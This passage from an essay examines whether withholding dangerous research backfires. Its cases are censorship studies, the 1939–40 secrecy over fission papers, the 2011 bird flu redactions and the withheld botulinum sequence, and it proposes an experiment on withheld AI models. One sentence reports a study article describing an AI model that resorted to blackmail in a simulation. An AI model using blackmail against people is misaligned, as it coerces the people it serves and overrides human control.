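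Worchel and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similar results. In 1971, Ashmore and colleagues found that students moved towards the position of a speech that a dean had banned, whether or not they had agreed with it before. In 1973, Worchel and Arnold found that a ban increased students' desire to hear a speech whether they liked or disliked the group that imposed it. In one version, the experimenter promised to play the speech despite the ban. Students who liked the group that had objected then became less interested in hearing it than students who knew of no ban, so the extra desire seems to have come from losing access.

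Worchel and colleagues concluded that a censor can't win people over by giving reasons, because students reacted in opposite ways to bans they considered equally justified. That goes further than their evidence, since the one ban that didn't backfire came with a reason. They also had only six small groups in each condition, all from one university. Saying on a questionnaire that you want to hear a tape takes almost no effort, while reproducing a withheld experiment can take years of work.

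### When censorship backfires, and when it works

In the best-known examples of censorship backfiring, an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who tried to have photographs of her Malibu home removed from the internet and made them famous. French intelligence also allegedly asked for part of an online encyclopedia article to be removed, and the article then became the most-viewed page on the site.

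Stories of censorship backfiring are a biased sample, because people retell the failures that became famous and don't hear about suppression that succeeded. The *Spycatcher* affair, which Bostrom cites, is weak evidence for the same reason. To find out how often censorship backfires, researchers need to choose cases without knowing how they ended, or at least measure everyone the censorship affected.

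Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, did the second of these. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts tagged with mainland locations from September and October. Their sample averaged 6,368 different users a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many.

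The block made Instagram less popular, so this was not a Streisand effect. But users who stayed had to get around the government's filters, and many used a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600% that day, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also surged.

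Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people look for a way to keep a habit and find one that also gives them access to other forbidden material. Almost 80% of the first accounts that new Twitter users followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, so politics wasn't what drew most of these users. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect mainly when a block is sudden, people have no good substitute, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading it.

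Withholding a model or paper that nobody outside the laboratory has used can't disrupt anyone's habits, so the gateway effect barely applies to GPT-2 or the bird flu studies. It applies better when a company withdraws a model that customers already rely on. Some customers might then learn to run a freely downloadable model with fewer safeguards and keep using it for other things.

Before the Instagram block, censorship in China mostly worked. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that about 0.026% of mainland internet users posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong, where the site was open. The little time and money it took to evade the filters was enough to deter most people. Hobbs and Roberts also cite work by Roberts showing that small obstacles work especially well when people don't notice the censorship, which fits the laboratory finding about silence.

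Lifting censorship may change little by itself. In a field experiment described in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China uncensored internet access. Access alone didn't lead them to read politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. The news changed their beliefs and attitudes, but they passed little of it on to other people.

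Events can provide that encouragement. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that the pandemic led more people to evade the filters, because people follow the news closely in a crisis. In both studies, access made little difference until people had a reason to look. Announcing that research is too dangerous to publish could give people such a reason, whereas quietly withholding it wouldn't.

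### Do warnings make AI seem more capable?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether withholding an AI model for safety reasons makes people think it is more capable. The closest study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, but one group of 97 Americans read articles about the dangers of AI instead. One article warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and another described a model that resorted to blackmail in a simulation.

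After reading, participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data favored a change over no change by a factor of about 147,000 for the first view and about 37 for the second. But on a combined measure of whether AI would match or replace human workers, the data favored no change by a factor of seven. That measure included questions such as whether AI would be as good as doctors within 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer it to a human teacher.

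So the articles made AI seem more harmful without clearly making it seem more capable. This is weak evidence about withheld models, because the articles discussed AI in general and the questions were mostly about the distant future. The results for individual questions about ability were inconclusive. Participants were also compared only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the study was about.

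Other recent studies cover parts of the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard book talk how dangerous they thought AI was and how much priority the risk deserved. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that how researchers present a chatbot changes which mental abilities people think it has. A similar method could test whether presenting a model as withheld changes what people think it can do.

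Researchers could give everyone the same description of a model and vary only what the company did with it:

| | No warning | Warning of danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | group 1 | group 2 |
| **Withheld** | group 3 | group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the warning alone, and comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of withholding. A fifth group could read that the company withheld the model because it lacked computing power, to see whether people discount withholding when it has an innocent explanation. Participants would rate the model's danger and, separately, predict its scores on specific tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, say a fifth of a standard deviation, each group would need about 400 people.

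That experiment would show whether withholding changes people's beliefs, but not whether it misleads them, for the same reason that the "declassified" stamps couldn't. To measure overrating, researchers would need real models that companies had withheld or released, with known test scores, and could pay participants for accurate predictions. They would need to recruit engineers and investors as well as the general public, because a rival laboratory's decision to build a similar model depends on what its experts believe.

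## Did silence about fission alert the Soviet Union?

In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a nuclear research programme. Flerov had noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded correctly that there was a secret project. The physicist Rudolf Peierls gave this account in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books*.

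Spies had sent Moscow a British report on the bomb six months before Flerov wrote, so his letter is weaker evidence than it seems that silence about fission alerted the Soviet Union. Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Physicists had tried to arrange the same silence three years earlier, and their failure shows the harm that publishing did.

### Why the pact of 1939 failed

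A neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more than one neutron, those can split further nuclei, and the reaction can sustain itself. In January 1939 nobody knew whether uranium released enough neutrons for this. Szilard wrote to Joliot to explain the possibility, warn of extremely dangerous bombs, and ask his opinion on secrecy.

Two days later Joliot got a second letter from New York, this one from Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia. Fermi wrote that he was working on fission and supposed every other nuclear laboratory was too. He didn't mention secrecy, which he had dismissed with "Nuts!" when Szilard suggested it. The French had heard from Szilard, an unemployed refugee, that he might later ask them to wait, but Fermi, a famous competitor, showed no sign of waiting. Weart found that in fact only Columbia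 was doing an experiment similar to the French one.

In mid-March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi hated the idea but accepted the majority's wish.

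Fermi decided when he saw the French paper that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that if the Americans kept quiet, Joliot would eventually have to join them, because they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner saw a risk that Americans who kept quiet would be at a disadvantage if foreigners published.

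On 31 March another friend, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help.

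The French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially one promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also feared that someone else would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They thought power stations would come much sooner than bombs.

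A mistaken press report made matters worse. On 24 February an American news agency, Science Service, reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. These neutrons emerged seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. The French concluded that the crucial fact was already public in America and that someone else had been credited with it. They replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late. Szilard explained the difference between the two results, but Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

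The request for secrecy may even have encouraged the French to publish. They were worried about priority, and they learned from Weisskopf's cable that the *Physical Review* already had American papers on neutron emission, which meant their rivals could publish at any moment.

### What the French paper set off

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and the journal published it on 22 April. It was the first estimate to cause a stir, but it was too high, as the true number is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

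Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two others independently wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper led to official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The letters followed the paper closely enough to make this convincing, but a pact would have hidden only the neutron count, not the idea of a bomb. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a study of reactions to the discovery, call it "common knowledge" in 1939 that such a weapon had come closer. Most nuclear physicists thought it was still too distant to worry about and left it to the next generation. The neutron count mattered because it made the prospect seem nearer. Other laboratories could have measured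 it eventually, but few had the equipment and the interest, so a pact might have delayed that result by some months.

### Self-censorship in 1940

Americans went on publishing about fission after their European colleagues stopped in September 1939. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names. His only answer came in April 1940, when an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

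Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to delay his own paper on reactors, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official policy was on the way, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

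On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step in Turner's sequence but hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support for his review committee.

Breit's plan succeeded where Szilard's had failed, partly because it needed only American editors and authors to agree. Breit also told journal editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, which would protect their claim to credit. Germany was also defeating France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

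### The number Germany got wrong

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found hardly any, so graphite, a common form of carbon, could serve as the moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded him to do so.

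Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart writes that publishing the American measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

Other accounts describe deeper problems in the German project. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway describes a divided community of scientists with little enthusiasm for the work. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Holloway has seen an estimate that the whole project employed about 1,000 people. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, blame wrong priorities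 and poor management. With the right number for carbon, German physicists would have had a cheaper moderator, but they would still have lacked the money, staff and political support to build a bomb.

The secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and came to see carbon as an unlikely choice. They too could have corrected their mistake if they had seen the American number.

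The Soviet case is less clear. Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. But Kovalchuk and colleagues quote an account of a 1940 conference talk by Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov said that carbon might work with enriched uranium, which contains more of the type that splits easily, if the carbon absorbed few enough neutrons. He had identified carbon's neutron absorption as the measurement he needed, and the Americans were keeping that measurement secret.

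No foreign physicist in Weart's account noticed that this number was missing. An entire subject disappearing from the journals is much easier to spot.

### What Flerov noticed

Soviet physicists suspected foreign interest in uranium before many American papers on fission had been withheld. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) quotes a July 1940 letter in which three senior scientists warned the Soviet government that England, the United States and Germany were working "feverishly" on nuclear energy with large budgets. Breit had begun his censorship only the month before, so missing American papers can hardly have been their evidence.

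Published papers had also been helping Soviet physicists think about bombs. Peierls had published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. According to Holloway, this paper prompted the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton to work on the problem. They calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but the German invasion of June 1941 prevented them from publishing. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued for military research on uranium, citing papers published mostly abroad. Maslov and two colleagues in Kharkov had already proposed a uranium weapon in 1940, but officials had practically ignored them.

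After the invasion, Soviet physicists abandoned nuclear research for war work. Flerov thought this was a mistake, but he couldn't convince his colleagues or government officials. The missing papers gave him a new argument. Kovalchuk and colleagues date their disappearance to the end of 1940, while Shamberg writes that no new results appeared after autumn 1941.

Flerov could be confident that the absence of American papers on fission was not due to chance. In January 1940 Turner reviewed nearly a hundred fission papers from the preceding year, or about eight a month from all countries. If only two a month were American and they appeared at random, the chance of six months without any would be *e*⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000.

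But ruling out chance doesn't prove there was a bomb project. Physicists abroad might have moved to other war work, as they had in the Soviet Union. That was a good explanation for the silence in Britain and Germany, where scientists had been withholding all kinds of militarily useful research since 1939. It was a poor one for the United States, which did not enter the war until December 1941.

Shamberg writes that Flerov believed nuclear weapons were under development in Britain, the United States and Germany. He was right about the first two, but Germany decided during the war not to go ahead with a bomb. Flerov could infer from the absence of fission papers that governments were keeping secrets, but not how much progress they had made.

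Flerov may also have had a more personal reason to notice the American silence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without a neutron striking them. The *Physical Review* published their report, but American physicists did not respond. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Herbert York's book *The Advisors*, which reports that, according to Igor Golovin, the "complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

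Golovin was Kurchatov's assistant and biographer, so he may well have known, but the quotation is third-hand and leaves out who was convinced and when. An unanswered paper is also weak evidence, because scientists ignore important work for many reasons. Ptak's own examples include Gregor Mendel's paper on heredity, which went unnoticed for more than thirty years. The lack of response to Flerov and Petrzhak would have been stronger evidence once American papers on fission had also stopped.

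If the claim is true, it points to a weakness in Breit's system. His committee could stop sensitive American papers, but the field would have looked normal only if American physicists had also kept discussing other people's discoveries.

### The spies and the letter

In July 1941 the Maud committee, a group of six British physicists, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent passed the report to Moscow by October, according to Holloway. The Soviet government did nothing with it. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British were trying to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*.

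Moscow then received several more warnings before Stalin acted:

| Date | What Soviet leaders received |
|---|---|
| September and October 1941 | Spies' reports on the British project, including the Maud report |
| March 1942 | A letter to Stalin, signed by Beria, summarising the British material |
| April 1942 | Flerov's letter to Stalin |
| Spring 1942 | A proposal for a nuclear weapons research centre from the physicist Abram Ioffe and the science official Sergei Kaftanov |
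| By September 1942 | Intelligence about German work on a bomb |

On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume research and report on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Shamberg judges that Flerov's letter was not decisive and that it added to the many intelligence reports already received. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit secret reports with changing the earlier assumption that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Kovalchuk and colleagues, writing for the institute that Kurchatov founded, give more credit to scientists whose opinions the intelligence supported. They also date Beria's intelligence summary for Stalin to autumn 1942 instead of March. If they are right, Stalin had seen less intelligence when Flerov wrote, and the letter could have mattered more.

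The letter may have helped in a way that another spy report could not, because the missing papers were a useful check on what the spies reported. Beria worried about forged information. Britain could easily have planted a false document on one agent, but it could hardly have kept fission papers out of American and German physics journals to make the document look true. It is not known whether Stalin or Beria thought of the missing papers this way.

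The lack of published papers may also have led to some of the spying. Shamberg writes that Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police, independently noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium. He asked Soviet intelligence officers in the United States, England, France and Germany to find out where the research was happening. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement*, an article on a researcher's blog, reports that Moscow sent out a questionnaire on atomic research in the summer of 1941, and that the British spy John Cairncross then began supplying secret documents.

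If Kvasnikov's observation prompted that questionnaire, the silence helped Moscow get the Maud report, so comparing Flerov's letter with the espionage understates the silence's effect. But this connection is a guess that combines two separate accounts. Shamberg took the Kvasnikov story from a book about a KGB file and gave no date for the requests. He also names Donald Maclean as the spy who supplied the first British material, while Holloway names Cairncross.

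Whatever persuaded Stalin in 1942, the project he ordered was small. By the end of April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, including 25 scientists. That September Kurchatov complained to Beria that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin turned the work into a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, according to Holloway. By then Soviet physicists also had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from the Smyth Report, an official American account of the bomb project. At most, then, the absence of fission papers from journals helped start a small research effort somewhat earlier.

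### What publication cost, and what silence cost

The French paper of April 1939 led Britain and Germany to start official research sooner. Szilard had mainly feared that Germany would benefit, but the German project made little progress. The British project produced the Maud report, which helped persuade President Roosevelt to explore a bomb and also reached Moscow through espionage. So the paper's largest effects came through Britain, an ally. Szilard could not have counted on that in 1939, when German physicists were among the best placed to use the result.

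The silence that began in 1940 delayed credit for American physicists by years, left British physicists underrating carbon, and helped at least one Soviet physicist, Flerov, work out that the United States had a secret project. But it also kept the carbon measurement and the recipe for plutonium out of print. Soviet leaders were already learning from spies that a bomb project existed, and nobody could learn how to build a reactor from the absence of papers. On this evidence, the censorship probably protected more than it revealed. That judgement depends on the spies, because Flerov's discovery would have been far more useful to Moscow if it had had no other source.

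Flerov could recognise the silence because he knew how often fission papers normally appeared. A field that averages one paper a year will go a whole year without one about 37% of the time, and nobody will find that odd. Fission research had been producing papers at least every week or two, so a few months without any were enough for him to notice. A rule against publishing that had applied from the beginning would have given him less to compare the silence with. It would not have hidden everything, because German chemists had already published the discovery of fission, and physicists everywhere would have wondered why nobody was following it up.

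Breit's committee could not withhold fission papers already published in 1939, but it could have made the later drop in publications less obvious by letting a steady supply of harmless fission papers through. The committee did approve some, but by 1942 Flerov was finding no fission papers. Another option was to withhold research on many subjects at once, as European scientists did when the war began. That makes it harder for a rival to tell which subject matters, but it also keeps a much larger amount of harmless research from people who could use it.

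## Did redaction make the 2011 bird flu studies seem deadlier?

In December 2011 the US government announced that it wanted details cut from two papers on bird flu, whereas American physicists had stopped publishing on fission in 1940 without announcing it. By February 2012, television viewers were hearing that one of the bird flu viruses had killed every ferret exposed to it through the air, when airborne infection had killed none. The alarm had started with the scientist who made the virus, three months before the government's announcement, though the announcement may have made the false story easier to believe.

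### What the two studies asked

H5N1 is a type of influenza that has devastated poultry flocks across Asia but seldom infects people. Cohen reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) that there were only about 600 confirmed human cases by March 2012, but nearly 60% of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed between people, but public health officials feared that a mutation would change this.

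Two groups of virologists, both funded by the US National Institutes of Health, asked whether H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. Both groups used ferrets, which virologists consider the best animal model of human flu, and produced viruses that spread between ferrets in separate cages.

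Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in nature and get early warning of a pandemic. More than a dozen flu experts told *Nature* that the work was valuable but unlikely to bring immediate benefits, because monitoring of flu viruses was too patchy and slow, according to *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Critics feared that terrorists would copy the viruses, or that one would escape from a lab.

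### From first alarm to full publication

Fouchier described his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. The conference newspaper quoted him as calling it "very bad news" and saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told *Science*, where he had submitted his paper, that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Headlines followed, and biosecurity experts objected to publication (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). Kawaoka, who had submitted his paper to *Nature*, said almost nothing in public.

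White House security staff saw both manuscripts and raised concerns with the health department, which asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, for advice. The board spent hundreds of hours on the question in closed meetings. On 20 December it announced that it had recommended redacting both papers. The vote was unanimous, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012).

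The board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both journals agreed to follow its advice if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was surprised to learn that no system for doing this existed.

The advice was also unusual. Journals had already published several papers that worried biosecurity experts, including one on making poliovirus from scratch and another on reconstructing the extinct 1918 flu virus (Resnik 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). Outsiders who knew this history had some reason to think the H5N1 papers must be worse.

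In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They later extended the moratorium, which lasted about a year. Kawaoka had kept silent until 25 January, when he argued in a *Nature* commentary that redaction would make the information harder for legitimate scientists to get without removing the risk, because enough was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus.

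The World Health Organization (WHO) brought flu researchers and health officials together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Most of them favoured running a campaign to inform the public and then publishing both papers in full. On 29 and 30 March the NSABB met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further clarifications.

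In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced on 19 April that he and the health secretary agreed. Fouchier also had to apply for a Dutch export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, nine months after the talk in Malta.

### What people believed and what the ferrets showed

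On 18 February ABC News reported that airborne transmission had killed "all 40 of the exposed animals" in neighbouring cages. *The New York Times* had called the lab-made strain a "doomsday virus", and some of the wilder reports speculated that it could wipe out half of humanity. Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that funded the research, said many people believed that one ferret's sneeze would kill all the ferrets in the next cages.

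Fouchier presented some of his data at a public meeting in Washington on 29 February. The table combines Cohen's account with MDedge's *New Details Further Blunt the H5N1 Flu Danger*.

| | What people had heard | What Fouchier reported on 29 February |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrets infected through the air | all 40 exposed ferrets died | no severe disease in any of seven |
| Ferrets infected through the nose | not widely discussed | one of eight severely ill, none dead |
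| Ferrets given very high doses in the lungs | not widely discussed | died |
| How well the virus spread | as efficiently as seasonal flu | less efficiently, with lower levels of virus |

Kawaoka's virus was even milder, as it was reputed to be. He reported in his January commentary that it had killed none of the ferrets and made them no sicker than the 2009 pandemic flu had, and that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it.

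A sample of seven ferrets is large enough to refute the television report but too small to show that the virus was safe. If airborne infection killed 60% of ferrets, the same share as among confirmed human patients, the chance of all seven surviving would be 0.4⁷, or about 1 in 600. If it killed 20%, all seven would survive about 21% of the time. If it killed 2%, they would survive about 87% of the time. A virus that killed 2% of the people it infected could still kill millions of people in a pandemic.

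Fouchier also made broader claims about people that the ferret experiments could not settle. He thought the 60% figure was too high because doctors probably missed many mild cases. He also expected most people to have some protection from past seasonal flu, since ferrets that had caught seasonal flu first did not become severely ill with ordinary H5N1. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member and the director of CIDRAP, told *Science* that no data beyond the animal experiments supported this and that plenty of real-world evidence contradicted it.

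### Where the error came from

Redaction can't explain why the alarm began, because Fouchier had called his virus one of the most dangerous possible before the board recommended redaction. His best-known remarks were about how well the virus spread, not how many ferrets it killed. But CIDRAP's January article, which drew on accounts of his Malta talk and later interviews, reported that the virus had killed the ferrets "in all cases". That false claim probably came from those accounts too.

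People also had an innocent reason to get this wrong. They knew that H5N1 had killed most patients with confirmed infections, so they could easily assume that a version that spread through the air would be just as deadly. Some ferrets also died after receiving very high doses in the lungs. Reporters who heard that ferrets had died and that ferrets had caught the virus through the air may have assumed that the airborne infections caused the deaths, although nobody has traced how the figure of 40 arose.

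Comparing the two papers also suggests that redaction alone was not enough to make a study seem deadlier. The board treated both papers the same way, but the story about dead ferrets became associated with the virus whose creator had spoken so dramatically about it. This is weak evidence, because it rests on two cases and because Kawaoka had publicly corrected the record on his own virus more than three weeks before the ABC report.

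People seem to have taken redaction as evidence of deadliness. When Kawaoka revealed that his virus had killed no ferrets, CIDRAP wrote that it was "not clear" why the board had wanted his paper redacted. His result makes the redaction puzzling only if redaction is supposed to mean that a virus is lethal. If specialist reporters made this inference, less informed readers probably did too.

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, told *Science* that the board was worried about a laboratory virus that could now spread between mammals and could also swap genes with other viruses, with unpredictable results. The redaction was therefore a fair signal that the viruses were transmissible, but not that they were lethal.

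#### Who could have corrected it?

The redaction did not prevent anyone from saying that the ferrets had survived. The board wanted the methods removed but the general conclusions published, and the number of dead ferrets was one of the results. Kawaoka's commentary appeared while the board's advice still stood. But there was other secrecy around the papers. Few people outside the two laboratories had read them, the board's members had sworn to keep its discussions confidential, and the Dutch government invoked export controls.

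The effect was clearest at the WHO meeting in Geneva. Fauci said that most participants, many of them flu researchers, had believed that the virus spread easily and killed every ferret it infected. They learned otherwise on 16 or 17 February, but they had signed a confidentiality agreement. When ABC News broadcast its report on the 18th, the participants already knew it was wrong. Fouchier and Fauci did not correct it publicly until the 29th.

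In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the NSABB, similarly writes that secrecy about the review led to unfounded assumptions, inaccurate leaks and reporting errors. The board could not answer them without breaking its own rules.

Publishing the original paper in December might not have prevented the error. Fauci told *Science* that the revisions mostly clarified old data rather than adding new data, so the first draft must have left room for misunderstanding. But only a few people were in a position to notice the error in February. If the paper had been published, hundreds of virologists would have read it, and some would have quickly noticed that the ferrets infected through the air had survived.

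Fouchier talked to journalists several times between September and February, and when he finally complained of "misperceptions", he blamed heavy press coverage. He did not respond when *Science* asked why his account had changed since Malta. Murdock and Koepsell point out that scientists gain from making their research visible, which would have encouraged bold claims in September. By February he was trying to get a paper published, so he had a reason to make the virus sound safer. The counts of sick and healthy ferrets are therefore better evidence than either of his descriptions.

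Redaction therefore probably did more to prolong the error than to create it, by making it more believable and by delaying the paper that would have refuted it. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public before and after 20 December, so it is unknown how much more believable redaction made the error. The full data on Fouchier's ferrets reached the public six months after the board's announcement.

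### Why the board changed its advice

Board members said they reversed their position in March because they were judging revised manuscripts, not because they had changed their minds, but the reversal looked like an admission that the board had overreacted. NIH had also distinguished between the two versions in February, when Fauci said that it still supported redacting the original manuscripts but wanted the researchers to revise them and the board to look again.

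More than the text had changed, however. Collins wrote that the board also considered the views of more flu experts, unpublished data on the spread of disease, and security information. At the end of the meeting's first day, the government issued a new policy on overseeing dual-use research, which Murdock and Koepsell think also influenced the decision.

The news that ferrets had survived can't have been decisive by itself. After the Washington meeting, *Science* contacted seven of the board's 23 members, and all seven said the new information had not, at first glance, changed their views. A month later, a third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper.

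Collins gave two reasons for publishing. The information would help officials watch for dangerous strains, and it did not appear to enable direct misuse. Neither reason depends on the virus being mild. In both the redaction and the reversal, the board was judging what readers could do with the paper, so it would have been a mistake to infer from either decision how lethal the virus was.

### The toxin that had an antidote

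The H5N1 researcher had data that contradicted the frightening story, but the scientists who withheld a botulinum toxin's genetic sequence seem to have believed their claim that existing antitoxins did not neutralise the toxin.

Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known and causes a paralysing illness called botulism. Doctors treat it with antibodies called antitoxins, which bind to the toxin and stop it working. Each antitoxin works against a particular type of toxin, and for decades scientists had recognised seven types, A to G. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an eighth, which they called type H.

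They meant to withhold the sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin, which was a reasonable precaution if no existing one worked. The sequence might have helped someone make the toxin, which would be more useful to an attacker if hospitals couldn't treat it.

The California group had been waiting for an antitoxin before releasing the toxin's sequence, but a suitable one had existed all along. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested the toxin and reported in 2015 that it was a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it.

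Withholding the sequence made this harder to discover. With it, any botulinum laboratory could have compared the toxin with known types and decided which antitoxins to test most carefully. In August 2014 Ehrlich still cited "a new botulinum toxin serotype" as an example of the problems that the H5N1 papers had raised.

Withholding affected perceived danger more directly in the botulinum case than it did with H5N1. Journalists could have corrected the ferret story at any time by getting a straight answer from Fouchier. The people who made the botulinum claim believed it, so others could correct it only by repeating the tests.

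The California group may still have been right not to publish everything at once. If the toxin really had resisted every antitoxin, withholding the details would have justified a delay of a year or two in checking it. But a decision to withhold depends on the test behind it being right, and in this case withholding also excluded some of the people who might have found the mistake. The group could have reduced the problem by privately sending samples and the sequence to several independent laboratories early on.

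### What US policy now says about publication

The H5N1 dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on conducting or publishing research that might create pandemic viruses. Epstein describes how the government wrote one over the next decade, mostly by attaching conditions to research funding. In 2013 the health department required researchers to expect to share their results broadly if they applied to do certain H5N1 experiments. White House guidance in 2017 changed the wording to "responsibly communicated", which allowed for results that might do harm if everyone had them.

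Few projects faced these conditions. The health department reviewed only four proposals under its 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. The gap may mean that some research went unreviewed or that some respondents misunderstood the definition, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

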